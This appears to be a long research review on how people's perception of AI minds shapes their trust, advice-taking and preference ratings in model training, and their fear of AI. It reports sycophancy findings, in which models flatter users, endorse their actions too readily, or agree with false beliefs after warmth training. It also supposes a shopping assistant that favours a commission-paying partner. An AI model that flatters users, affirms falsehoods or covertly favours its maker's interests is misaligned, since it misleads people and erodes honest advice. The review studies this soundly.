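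People's stated trust may also differ from their behavior. In another study that Everett and colleagues cite, people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but both kinds of advice changed their judgments about as much. Other people say they trust a system and then don't use it.

### A self-driving car called Iris

In an early experiment, *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The second group heard much the same script from the experimenter, so the voice gave Iris's group little extra information.

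Towards the end, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers measured how much each participant's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The researchers took a calm reaction as a sign of trust.

People whose self-driving car was named Iris saw more of a mind in it than people whose car had no name, and they reacted more calmly to the crash (d = 0.68, a fairly large difference). They also blamed their car less for the crash, which was the other driver's fault. But their reported trust in the car was not significantly higher (p = 0.14).

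The experiment concerned only trust in the car's competence, though it is often cited as evidence that anthropomorphism raises trust. The researchers measured how much of a mind people saw by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Anyone who thinks a car can anticipate events already has a reason to think it drives well. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would trust a car more if they thought it had feelings. A friendly voice may also calm people in a crash, whatever they think of the car's driving.

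The two self-driving cars had the same abilities, so the name and voice gave people no good reason to trust Iris more. Carmakers have a commercial interest in this effect. Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that a General Motors grant funded the research, and that the industry's major challenge was getting people to use self-driving cars.

### Taking advice from ChatGPT

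Colombatto and colleagues tested how people's views of ChatGPT's mind relate to whether they take its advice. In July and August 2024, they asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier, so the researchers could control its accuracy and format.

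Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental capacities. Ten, such as memory and planning, concerned intelligence (the study's term for agency), and ten, such as happiness and fear, concerned experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, 43 per cent gave the lowest possible rating.

When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their own answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched considerably more often, while those who thought it more capable of experiences such as emotions switched slightly less often, perhaps because they expected an emotional adviser to be less reliable on factual questions.

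People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said that they trusted it more, but they were no more likely to take its advice:

| Measure of trust | Correlation with attributed consciousness |
|---|---|
| Taking the advice | −0.10 |
| Stated trust in the advice on this task | 0.11 |
| Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | 0.25 |

These correlations are all small. The largest accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences between people in stated trust, and the smallest for 1 per cent of the differences in advice-taking. The researchers had planned for 200 participants but added more when the first results were inconclusive, so they relied mainly on Bayesian analysis, which is less affected by such changes. They found strong evidence that people who gave higher consciousness ratings did not take more advice, but no real evidence that they took less.

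The researchers measured how much of a mind people saw in ChatGPT but did not try to change it, so they cannot say that seeing more intelligence *makes* people take more advice. Enthusiasm for technology could lead someone both to rate ChatGPT as intelligent and to follow its advice. People could also rate it as intelligent to justify having followed its advice, but this is less likely because the ratings were about the same whether people gave them before or after the questions. The link between how conscious people thought ChatGPT was and how much they said they trusted it may partly reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to give high ratings will score high on both, but this habit would not affect whether they switch answers.

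The mismatch between words and behaviour is the reverse of the one in the car experiment, where people reacted more calmly but didn't report significantly more trust. One possible reason is that people decide whether to change an answer but don't choose how startled they look.

Taking the advice did not make participants more accurate. They answered 62.7 per cent of the questions correctly before seeing it and 63.1 per cent afterwards. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so when the two disagreed, each was right about half the time. But participants who got better advice were no more likely to follow it. They received no feedback on their answers, so they had little basis for judging the advice except what they already believed about ChatGPT.

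Chen and colleagues used short videos to change how people saw language models. They describe the effects on how much people relied on the models' factual answers as "nuanced". The companionship video led people to attribute more feeling to the models, but also more reasoning and memory, so it could not isolate the effect of attributing feeling.

### Warmth and competence

Kadambi and colleagues changed the chatbot's behaviour instead. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show two qualities, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. The qualities were warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone thinks and feels, while affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Each participant had 18 interactions with the chatbot, two for each combination of levels, and rated it on seven-point scales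 after each pair of interactions.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |

The chatbot's competence had by far the largest effect on trust, while its warmth mainly affected how human it seemed. Participants who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle with the chatbot rated it as more human than those who discussed biology or history, but did not trust it more.

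This is a stronger test than a correlation because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved. But warmth and competence were hard to separate. Participants thought the warmest chatbot was slightly more competent than the coldest one, which may explain part of warmth's effect on trust. They also thought the most competent chatbot was warmer than the least competent one. Most of the gain in trust came from raising competence from minimal to medium, so making an already capable chatbot more capable may do little to increase trust.

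Participants were probably right to trust the competent chatbot more, since a chatbot told to be incompetent should give worse answers. Trust based on warmth is more worrying, because a friendly tone doesn't make an answer about biology more likely to be true. The participants were 21 years old on average, and many were students. The researchers treated trust as a single rating, so some participants may have been judging the chatbot's accuracy and others its goodwill.

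### Do people expect a smarter AI to be a better one?

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong argue that an AI system can be good at its job without having good intentions, though people might expect the two to go together. Their orthogonality thesis holds that an AI system could be extremely good at achieving its goals whatever those goals are. Armstrong gives the example of a chess computer, which would not start feeding the hungry however good it became at chess.

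Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), tested what the public expects in nine studies with 3,895 people, most of them British. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, who started with very low intelligence. A breakthrough, a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI, then made him or it extremely intelligent. The researchers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards, so the breakthrough should not have suggested better goals. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7 before and after it:

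| Rating | Increase for Tom | Increase for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence: understands and can explain right and wrong | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Moral motivation: wants to help, avoid harm and be fair | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.2 (not significant) | 2.0 |

A more intelligent AI may well understand moral rules better, but participants also expected OmegaAI to care more about following them, and they expected this more of OmegaAI than of Tom. In a separate study that compared intelligent and unintelligent versions of each, participants trusted the highly intelligent AI as much as the human.

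In the last study, the researchers asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI. Participants who expected a larger increase in moral motivation also expected a larger increase in trustworthiness. When the researchers controlled for expected motivation, expecting more moral competence was associated with slightly less trust, much as people might distrust a clever person whose motives are in doubt. Participants also expected the smarter OmegaAI to be more dangerous, so trust and fear are not simply opposites.

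People have some reason to expect a cleverer AI to be more trustworthy, since more capable current models do tend to agree better with human moral judgments. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If so, people who trust a model because it is clever may be right only because it was also trained for safety, and they could be badly wrong about a clever model whose developers skipped that training. Some participants may have assumed that any company able to build a clever AI would also train it to behave well.

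Starting from an AI with very low intelligence may have exaggerated the effect. Such an AI hardly seems able to care about anything, so some of the increase in perceived moral motivation may only mean that participants now thought OmegaAI could have motives. That would not explain why they assumed the motives were good. The studies also asked for opinions about imaginary agents, so nobody had to rely on OmegaAI.

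### Does it matter whether an AI can feel?

Perceived agency therefore seems to increase both kinds of trust. People rely on an intelligent system because they expect it to be right, and they tend to assume it means well. Perceived experience does not seem to increase performance trust, and may slightly reduce it. Its effect on relationship trust is much less clear, because none of these experiments measured that effect directly.

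There are reasons to expect people to trust an AI more when they see a mind in it. Bigman (2018) notes that people often think moral decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health than when they want to know whether Colombia has more people than Germany. They also found that frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice on populations less often. These users may value AI for its company without thinking it especially reliable on facts.

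However, Kadambi and colleagues found that affective empathy made people feel slightly closer to the chatbot without making them trust it more, even though half the topics were personal. A few minutes of conversation in an experiment may not be enough for relationship trust to develop.

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who already used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. They analysed two weeks of diary entries, chat transcripts, and interviews. All 24 participants mentioned convenience. The chatbot replied quickly and was available when friends were not, and someone might give the same reasons for using a search engine.

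Users also trusted the chatbots more as the replies became more personal and familiar, and because they felt in control of the conversation. The chatbots' personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to encourage some of this trust while making it harder for users to remember that they were talking to a machine. Volpato and colleagues chose only frequent users, so the study cannot show how many others tried a chatbot for support and decided not to trust it. But it suggests that people can confide in a chatbot without first deciding that it has feelings.

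### Trusting a machine because it is a machine

Someone who takes the tool view won't trust an AI system because it seems kind, but may trust it too much for a different reason. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, showed this in seven experiments with between 52 and 113 people each. In most of them, participants saw a series of choices, such as which of two grainy images contained a faint pattern, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident the chooser was in each one. The researchers told them that some choices came from a person and others from a robot or a computer algorithm, but had generated both sets in the same way, with the same accuracy and speed.

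| Task | Confidence attributed to the person | Confidence attributed to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, "robot" | 46 | 54 |
| Finding the pattern, "computer algorithm" | 48 | 57 |
| Comparing populations, "computer algorithm" | 59 | 63 |
| Naming the emotion on a face, "computer algorithm" | 70 | 70 |

Participants also rated the machine as more competent and more trustworthy than the person, except in the emotion task. In another experiment, they looked for the pattern themselves and then received advice. When the adviser disagreed with them, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. This result is the clearest evidence here of misplaced trust, because the algorithm's advice was no better than the person's.

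The cause seems to be that people expect machines to be accurate. In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. The two algorithms then became equally accurate, but participants still thought the previously better one was more confident. People probably expect machines to be good at finding patterns and remembering facts but not at reading emotions, which would explain why the difference disappeared in the emotion task.

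"Tool view" is a little odd as a name for this, because participants were rating the machine's confidence, which is a mental state. But they could have treated confidence as simply the chance that the machine was right. The important finding for trust is that the word "algorithm" made people defer more, although it suggests neither warmth nor feelings.

People who see AI as a tool may also think it is neutral, reasoning that a machine has no interests of its own and so no reason to mislead anyone. These experiments did not test this belief, since nobody stands to gain from a wrong answer about a faint pattern. The belief could lead people astray when the company that built the AI has something to gain. For example, a shopping assistant might rank a partner company's products first because its maker earns a commission on them. A customer who would be suspicious of a salesperson on commission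 may accept the list because a computer produced it.

People can also wrongly assume that an AI is impartial when they see it as an agent. Participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected moral motivation, which included being unbiased and impartial, to increase with intelligence. One customer may therefore trust the shopping assistant because it seems too intelligent to be unfair, while another may trust it because it is only a machine.

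The two views may differ more in how people react to mistakes. Everett and colleagues report that trust in AI falls quickly when people see it fail, especially at something they consider easy. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research that found people are slower to lose trust in a human-like system. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, participants came to think the machine was less confident as they watched it make choices, some of them wrong, but they kept overestimating its confidence. A biased shopping assistant might keep a customer's trust much longer, because each product it recommends can still be good.

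## Do the ratings used to train AI models show the bias?

AI companies train chatbots partly on preference data, which records people's choices between two answers to the same question. These raters may be paid workers or ordinary users. The company collects thousands of their choices and trains the model to give more answers like the chosen ones. If most raters like or dislike answers that sound as if a person wrote them, training will make such answers more or less common.

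### How choices become habits

In one common method, the company first trains a separate reward model to give each answer a score. The scores have to fit the raters' choices according to this formula:

chance that a rater chooses A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, while limiting how much its writing can change. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, has the same aim but trains the chatbot on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

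Even a weak preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose two answers contain the same facts, but one opens with a friendly remark, and raters choose the friendly one 55 per cent of the time. By the formula, its score is about 0.2 higher. The effect of that difference depends on a setting that controls how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour. At a common value of 0.1, perfect training would multiply the odds of a friendly answer by e^(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 7. A chatbot that wrote the friendly version half the time before training would write it 88 per cent of the time afterwards.

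If half the raters like friendly remarks and half dislike them equally, the remarks won't change the average score. But a taste that most raters share will affect the average, and hiring more raters with the same taste only makes the model learn it more precisely. Raters are only one influence on a model, because companies also train models with written rules, automatic checks of code and mathematics, and other models as judges.

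### The same words under a different label

The simplest way to test whether people's views of AI affect their ratings is to show them the same text and change only who they think wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues did this in nine studies with 6,282 people in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that an AI was writing it and others that another participant was.

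Participants who thought a person had written to them found the reply more empathic (d = 0.34). With this effect size, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.47).

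In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people also rated identical advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought it came from an AI. The experiment found no effect on how easy the advice was to understand. Advice attributed to a human and an AI together was rated no higher than advice attributed to an AI alone.

These drops are fairly small, and better writing can make up for them. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied both the real author of a reply and the author named on its label. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the AI label lowered the ratings. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies were rated equally. *What is Artificial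 Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports a similar experiment with replies from ChatGPT and from physicians. The real author and the supposed author both had large effects on empathy ratings, and ChatGPT's replies were rated highest when they were attributed to a physician.

People also choose differently when they pick an author before seeing any text. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether to receive a sympathetic reply from a human or an AI, then received a real one from that source. They chose the human more often, but rated the replies higher when they had chosen the AI. Preference data record choices between texts, so they could miss a strong preference for human company.

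### Is the drop about minds?

The empathy results fit the finding that people attribute very little experience to AI. Rubin and colleagues found that the drop came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring. In Zhao's replication, the label affected how much participants thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but had no significant effect on how well they thought the writer understood them (p = 0.078). Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) also assume that people see AI as unable to feel or care, and that feeling and caring make support effective.

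But people rate AI text lower even when it expresses no feelings. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi's explanation is that people assume an AI did all the work. Someone can distrust that process without having a view on whether AI has feelings.

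Marking down an AI's sympathy is not necessarily a mistake either, because many people value a condolence note more if its author was actually sorry. Letting the label affect a judgment about the text alone is harder to defend, and this happened in an experiment on literary style. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used passages from a book in which Raymond Queneau retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of these, then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched a given style.

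| Labels on the two passages | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI judges' choices of GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. The AI judges still showed the bias when the researchers used the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame cannot explain all of it. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference for news summaries, rephrased text and persuasive writing labelled "Human Generated", even though raters could not tell AI and human text apart without labels.

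The result for AI judges matters because companies increasingly use models to produce preference data. Haverals and Martin suggest that the judges absorbed the bias from people, partly through preference data. If so, a human bias could pass from raters to a judge and from the judge to the next model. They did not test this explanation, and the judges could have learned the bias solely from what people write about AI.

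These experiments show that a belief about who wrote a text can change its rating, but they do not show that this happens in ordinary preference data. Raters who compare chatbots usually know that both answers come from AI, so this gives them no reason to favor either one. People also do not reliably prefer human writing when it is unlabeled. In the experiment on style, participants chose GPT-4's passages slightly more often than human ones when there were no labels. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also found that people do not always prefer human text, particularly when they can't identify its source. Raters' views of AI are more likely to matter when one of two AI answers sounds more human.

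### Measuring human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, developed a measure of human-like tone, meaning how much a text reads as if a particular person had said it. They used GPT-2, an early language model that can estimate how likely any string of words is. For a text s, the score is

T(s) = ln( [P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)] ÷ P("It said" + s) )

Here P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns, averaged over 100 runs. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of the text. A positive score means the text sounds more like a person than an impersonal source, and a negative score means the opposite.

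"Hello!" gets a positive score, because people say hello and things rarely do. If GPT-2 found "He said Hello!" and "She said Hello!" together three times as likely as "It said Hello!", the score would be ln 3, or about 1.1. A line of code such as `def reverse_sentence(sentence):` gets a negative score. If the "he" and "she" versions together were half as likely as the "it" version, the score would be ln 0.5, or about −0.7. (The researchers report the signs of these scores, but the ratios here are invented.)

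Texts with high scores contain more pronouns, especially "I", and more words that express warmth. Texts with low scores are more analytical, with longer words and sentences. To check the measure, four students judged whether each of 120 texts seemed to come from something human-like. They largely agreed with each other, and their judgments matched the scores. But the students were doing closely related research and knew the project, so people unfamiliar with it would have been a better check.

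The measure covers only tone, so a witty argument or a clever proof may strike a reader as very human and still score low. Tone also overlaps only partly with warmth, which the researchers measured by comparing how likely a text is after phrases such as "The friend said" and "The enemy said". The two scores had a correlation of 0.45 in AI answers.

### Which answers raters chose

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky applied the measure to five collections of preference data with more than 400,000 examples in all:

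| Collection | Who wrote the answers | Who chose between them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users, by voting |
| HH-RLHF | AI models | Paid raters |
| UltraFeedback | AI models | An AI model |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | More than 20 AI models | Visitors to a website |
| PRISM | More than 20 AI models | 1,500 people in 75 countries |

In all five collections, the chosen answers had a slightly less human-like tone, on average, than the rejected answers to the same prompts. The researchers conclude that users prefer less human-like answers, but people chose between AI answers in only three of the collections. Reddit users voted on one another's comments, and a model made the choices in UltraFeedback.

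The difference was largest in PRISM, where many conversations concern politics, religion and other questions of value. The paper gives average scores of 0.08 for the chosen answers and 0.04 for the rejected ones, which would make the chosen answers more human-like. These numbers seem to be swapped, because the paper then describes the chosen answers as 4 per cent less human-like and reports lower scores for chosen answers throughout.

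A difference of four per cent is small. Suppose someone had to guess whether an answer followed "he or she said" or "it said", and both were equally likely beforehand. Based on the scores, the chance of "he or she" would be 52 per cent for a typical rejected answer in PRISM and 51 per cent for a typical chosen one. A reader would hardly notice this, though a few of the thousands of pairs in the average could differ much more.

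The exception in PRISM was conversations that opened with a greeting, where the chosen answers were about 3 per cent *more* human-like, although this difference was not statistically significant. A friendly reply such as "Hi! How can I help you?" may suit a greeting better than an impersonal one. In the Chatbot Arena data, the chosen answers were less human-like on every topic, including life advice and creative writing, although the difference for mathematics was not significant.

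Raters' preferences about tone did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. Raters who see a mind in AI could still choose differently from those who don't, because people of the same age and gender can disagree about whether AI has a mind.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 500 pairs of answers picked at random from three of the collections, and its answers became less human-like. Raters had chosen answers partly for their less human-like tone, or for something that goes along with it, and training passed that preference on to the model.

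### Tone or something else?

Human-like answers in these collections also differed from the others in ways that have nothing to do with how people see AI.

Length may partly explain the preference. Texts that scored low for sounding human tended to be longer, so raters may have chosen fuller answers that happened to sound less human. AI judges often favour longer answers, which could affect UltraFeedback in particular.

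Many of the rejected answers in the paper's examples were also unhelpful. When a user asked how to animate something on a web page, the rejected answer was a request for more context, while the chosen one explained how to do it. Another rejected answer began with a description of the model as "a responsible and honest assistant" and a list of what it could not do. Refusals, apologies and requests for clarification tend to contain "I", which raises the score for human-like tone. A rater who rejects them may only want the question answered.

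Differences in model quality could also distort the result. Several of the rejected answers came from weak models such as Dolly and Falcon, and the chosen ones from stronger models such as GPT-4. If the weak models' answers were chattier and less accurate, raters who preferred accuracy would appear to dislike chat. When a user asked Dolly its age, for example, it answered 30, which sounds human but is false. Comparing answers to the same prompt does not remove these differences, because they exist within each pair.

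The same paper describes a benchmark in which 94 per cent of the wrong solutions to one set of mathematics problems contained the word "I", compared with almost none of the right ones. A model trained on these solutions could learn to avoid "I" without learning any mathematics.

All the models in the collections date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models refuse reasonable requests less often and make fewer simple errors, so raters can more often choose between answers by tone. It is hard to predict from the old data whether they would still choose the less human-like answer.

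Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also ran an experiment that avoids some of these problems. They trained Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs of answers in which the chosen answer scored as less human-like than the rejected one. People in the United States then compared the new model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts where the new model's answer was clearly less human-like, with three people judging each pair. The new model's answer won for 40 per cent of prompts and the original's for 36 per cent, and neither won for the rest.

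This difference is not statistically significant. If people had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in ten. The gap was wider for prompts from PRISM (44 to 35 per cent) and almost disappeared for those from UltraFeedback (38 to 37 per cent).

Even a clear win would not have shown that tone was responsible, because the new model had learned from chosen answers that were probably better in other ways too. A fairer comparison would have been with the model that the researchers trained on random pairs, which had the same amount of training without the selection for tone. The experiment is better evidence that a company can make a model sound less human without annoying its users. The method matters, because when the researchers simply instructed a model to sound less human, people disliked its answers and found them "mechanical" or "robotic".

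### What raters said

The participants who explained their choices most often said they liked the less human-like answers for being "less wordy" and "more to the point", reasons that have little to do with minds. Others preferred the original model because it was friendlier.

But a few participants objected to a machine claiming feelings it doesn't have. One prompt came from a parent who wanted to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model began by saying how sorry it was, while the other said that telling a child is difficult and then gave advice. One participant chose the second answer and disliked the first for "implying that it's sorry", because AI does not feel things. Another complained about models that "pretend to care".

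These participants apparently judged the answers by their beliefs about AI. They saw the model as an object, so its sympathy struck them as false. A participant who thought the model might really be sorry could have read the same words as kind. However, the comments were optional and the paper quotes only some of them, so they cannot show how many raters think this way. People also give reasons after the fact, and someone who rejected an answer because it was too long may say it was insincere.

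### Flattery

People who dislike an apology from a chatbot may still enjoy being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too much. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

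Participants rated the flattering version's answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. An experiment with 804 people and imaginary conflicts found the same increases in quality ratings and willingness to return. But the experiments compared the flattering chatbot only with one that took the other side. Some of the difference could come from people's dislike of criticism, and a balanced answer might have done as well as a flattering one.

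In the experiment with imaginary conflicts, the researchers also varied tone. Half the answers sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", and half sounded like a machine. Tone made no difference to whether participants thought they were in the right, but a friendly tone made them trust the model's morals more, mainly when it disagreed with them. The researchers don't report a significant effect of tone on ratings of quality, which are the nearest equivalent to preference data.

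This experiment separates what an answer says from how human it sounds, which the collections of preference data can't do. It suggests that raters care more about agreement than tone. An answer can easily flatter the user without sounding like a friend, as "Your decision was justified" does.

The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people. In the added experiment, the researchers told participants that the advice came from either a human or an AI. The Decoder reports that knowing an AI had written it did not protect people from its influence. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, flattering chatbots appealed more to people who saw them as objective. This would fit the assumption that a tool is neutral. But the flattery could also have made the chatbots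 seem objective, because people readily call a verdict objective when it goes in their favour.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues warn that training models on users' immediate satisfaction will make them more sycophantic, and think this has probably happened already. In their tests, 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. We would expect this result if raters reward flattery, but a company could also produce it by instructing its model to be supportive.

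### The cost of warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training models to sound warmer makes them less accurate. They used five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained the five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

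The warmer models made more mistakes, especially when a user was sad or had a false belief:

| User's message | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question from a user who feels sad | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For example, a user might say they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original models tended to correct the user, while the warm ones more often sympathised and agreed.

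The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the basic increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, so retraining alone was not the cause. Except for the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

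Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might reduce accuracy. In the human conversations that models learn from, kindness and honesty often conflict, so a model that learns one may lose some of the other. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness. The experiment does not test the second explanation, because the warm answers came from GPT-4o's rewriting, not from raters' choices. It shows how much accuracy models would lose if raters did prefer warmth.

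It is unclear whether people prefer warmer answers. In the five collections, the answers people chose were less warm and less human-like. But in the experiments by Kadambi and colleagues, people trusted a warm chatbot slightly more. The setting may explain the difference, since a person in distress may want much more sympathy than someone who needs help with a server. If a company trains one model on everyone's choices, that model could be too cold for the first person and too warm for the second.

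### A test of raters' own views

None of these studies measured how much of a mind each rater sees in AI and then checked which answers that rater chose. A fairly simple study could do this. Researchers would first ask raters how much they think AI can reason and feel, using questions like those Colombatto and colleagues asked about ChatGPT. They would then show the raters pairs of answers with the same facts and length, one in a human-like tone and one in a plain tone. They would tell half the raters that people wrote both answers and the other half that an AI did.

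Using the same label for both answers in a pair is important. If one answer had a human label and the other an AI label, raters could choose by the label and ignore the tone. With a shared label, the researchers can see whether raters accept "I'm so sorry" from a person and reject it from a machine. They could analyse the choices with this equation:

log-odds of choosing the human-like answer = a + b × E + c × L + d × (E × L)

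E is how much experience the rater attributes to AI, and L is 1 if the rater thinks an AI wrote the answers and 0 if not. If mind perception matters, d should differ from zero and b should be close to zero, because a rater's opinion of AI should affect choices between AI answers but not between human ones. The researchers could add agency in the same way.

Different reasons for choosing an answer would leave different patterns:

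| Why raters choose as they do | Expected result |
|---|---|
| They find sympathy from a machine false | They reject the human-like tone under the AI label only, most of all if they think AI feels nothing |
| They find friendly remarks a waste of time | They reject it under both labels, whatever they think of AI |
| They respond to friendliness out of habit | They favour it under both labels, whatever they think of AI |

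Colombatto and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.10 between how conscious people thought ChatGPT was and how often they took its advice. Researchers would need about 780 raters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a link that weak, and more if each rater made only a few choices. PRISM had 1,500 raters, so a project of that size could test for one by adding a few questions about AI's mental capacities.

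A link could still have another cause, such as loneliness, which might lead people both to see a mind in AI and to like a friendly tone. To check this, the researchers could show a random half of the raters the companionship video that Chen and colleagues used, which makes people attribute slightly more feeling to language models. They could also train one copy of a small model on the choices of raters who see the most mind in AI, and another on those of raters who see the least. If only the first copy began telling users it was sorry, raters' beliefs about AI would have changed how the model behaves.

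## Does seeing AI as an agent make people more afraid of it?

In the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 51 per cent of US adults said in 2021 that AI might harm them personally, and 48 per cent agreed in 2023 that it was likely to cause human extinction. People may fear AI because they see it as an agent whose goals could conflict with theirs. But they can also fear losing their jobs, or distrust the companies that make AI, without seeing it as an agent.

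Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which also cites these figures. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data. If seeing AI as an agent causes fear, people should become more afraid when they read about a system that acts on its own goals.

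### An assistant called Corion

Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The researchers varied its autonomy (its capacity to govern itself) and its sentience (its capacity to sense and feel), which are close to the agency and experience that other researchers measure.

In the first experiment, 254 people read one of two descriptions of Corion. In one, Corion could switch itself on at any time. When a cool breeze blew in, it switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. In the other, Corion stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Participants rated Corion's mental capacities, then said how far they agreed that "robots/AIs" may be harmful and whether they supported bans on advanced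 AI.

Describing Corion as autonomous raised its perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. It raised the perceived harmfulness of AI by only 0.28 standard deviations, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, and had no detectable effect on support for bans.

The second experiment, with 256 people, varied sentience instead. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. This raised perceived harm by 0.32 standard deviations and support for bans by 0.30, so sentience seemed at least as frightening as autonomy. However, participants also rated the sentient Corion 37 points higher on autonomy, which the description had not mentioned. They may have feared it because they assumed it was autonomous, not because it had feelings.

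The last two experiments could separate the two explanations, because every participant learned whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the statistics in the paper.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Sentience: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
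|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied | Not significant | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 | Not varied | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

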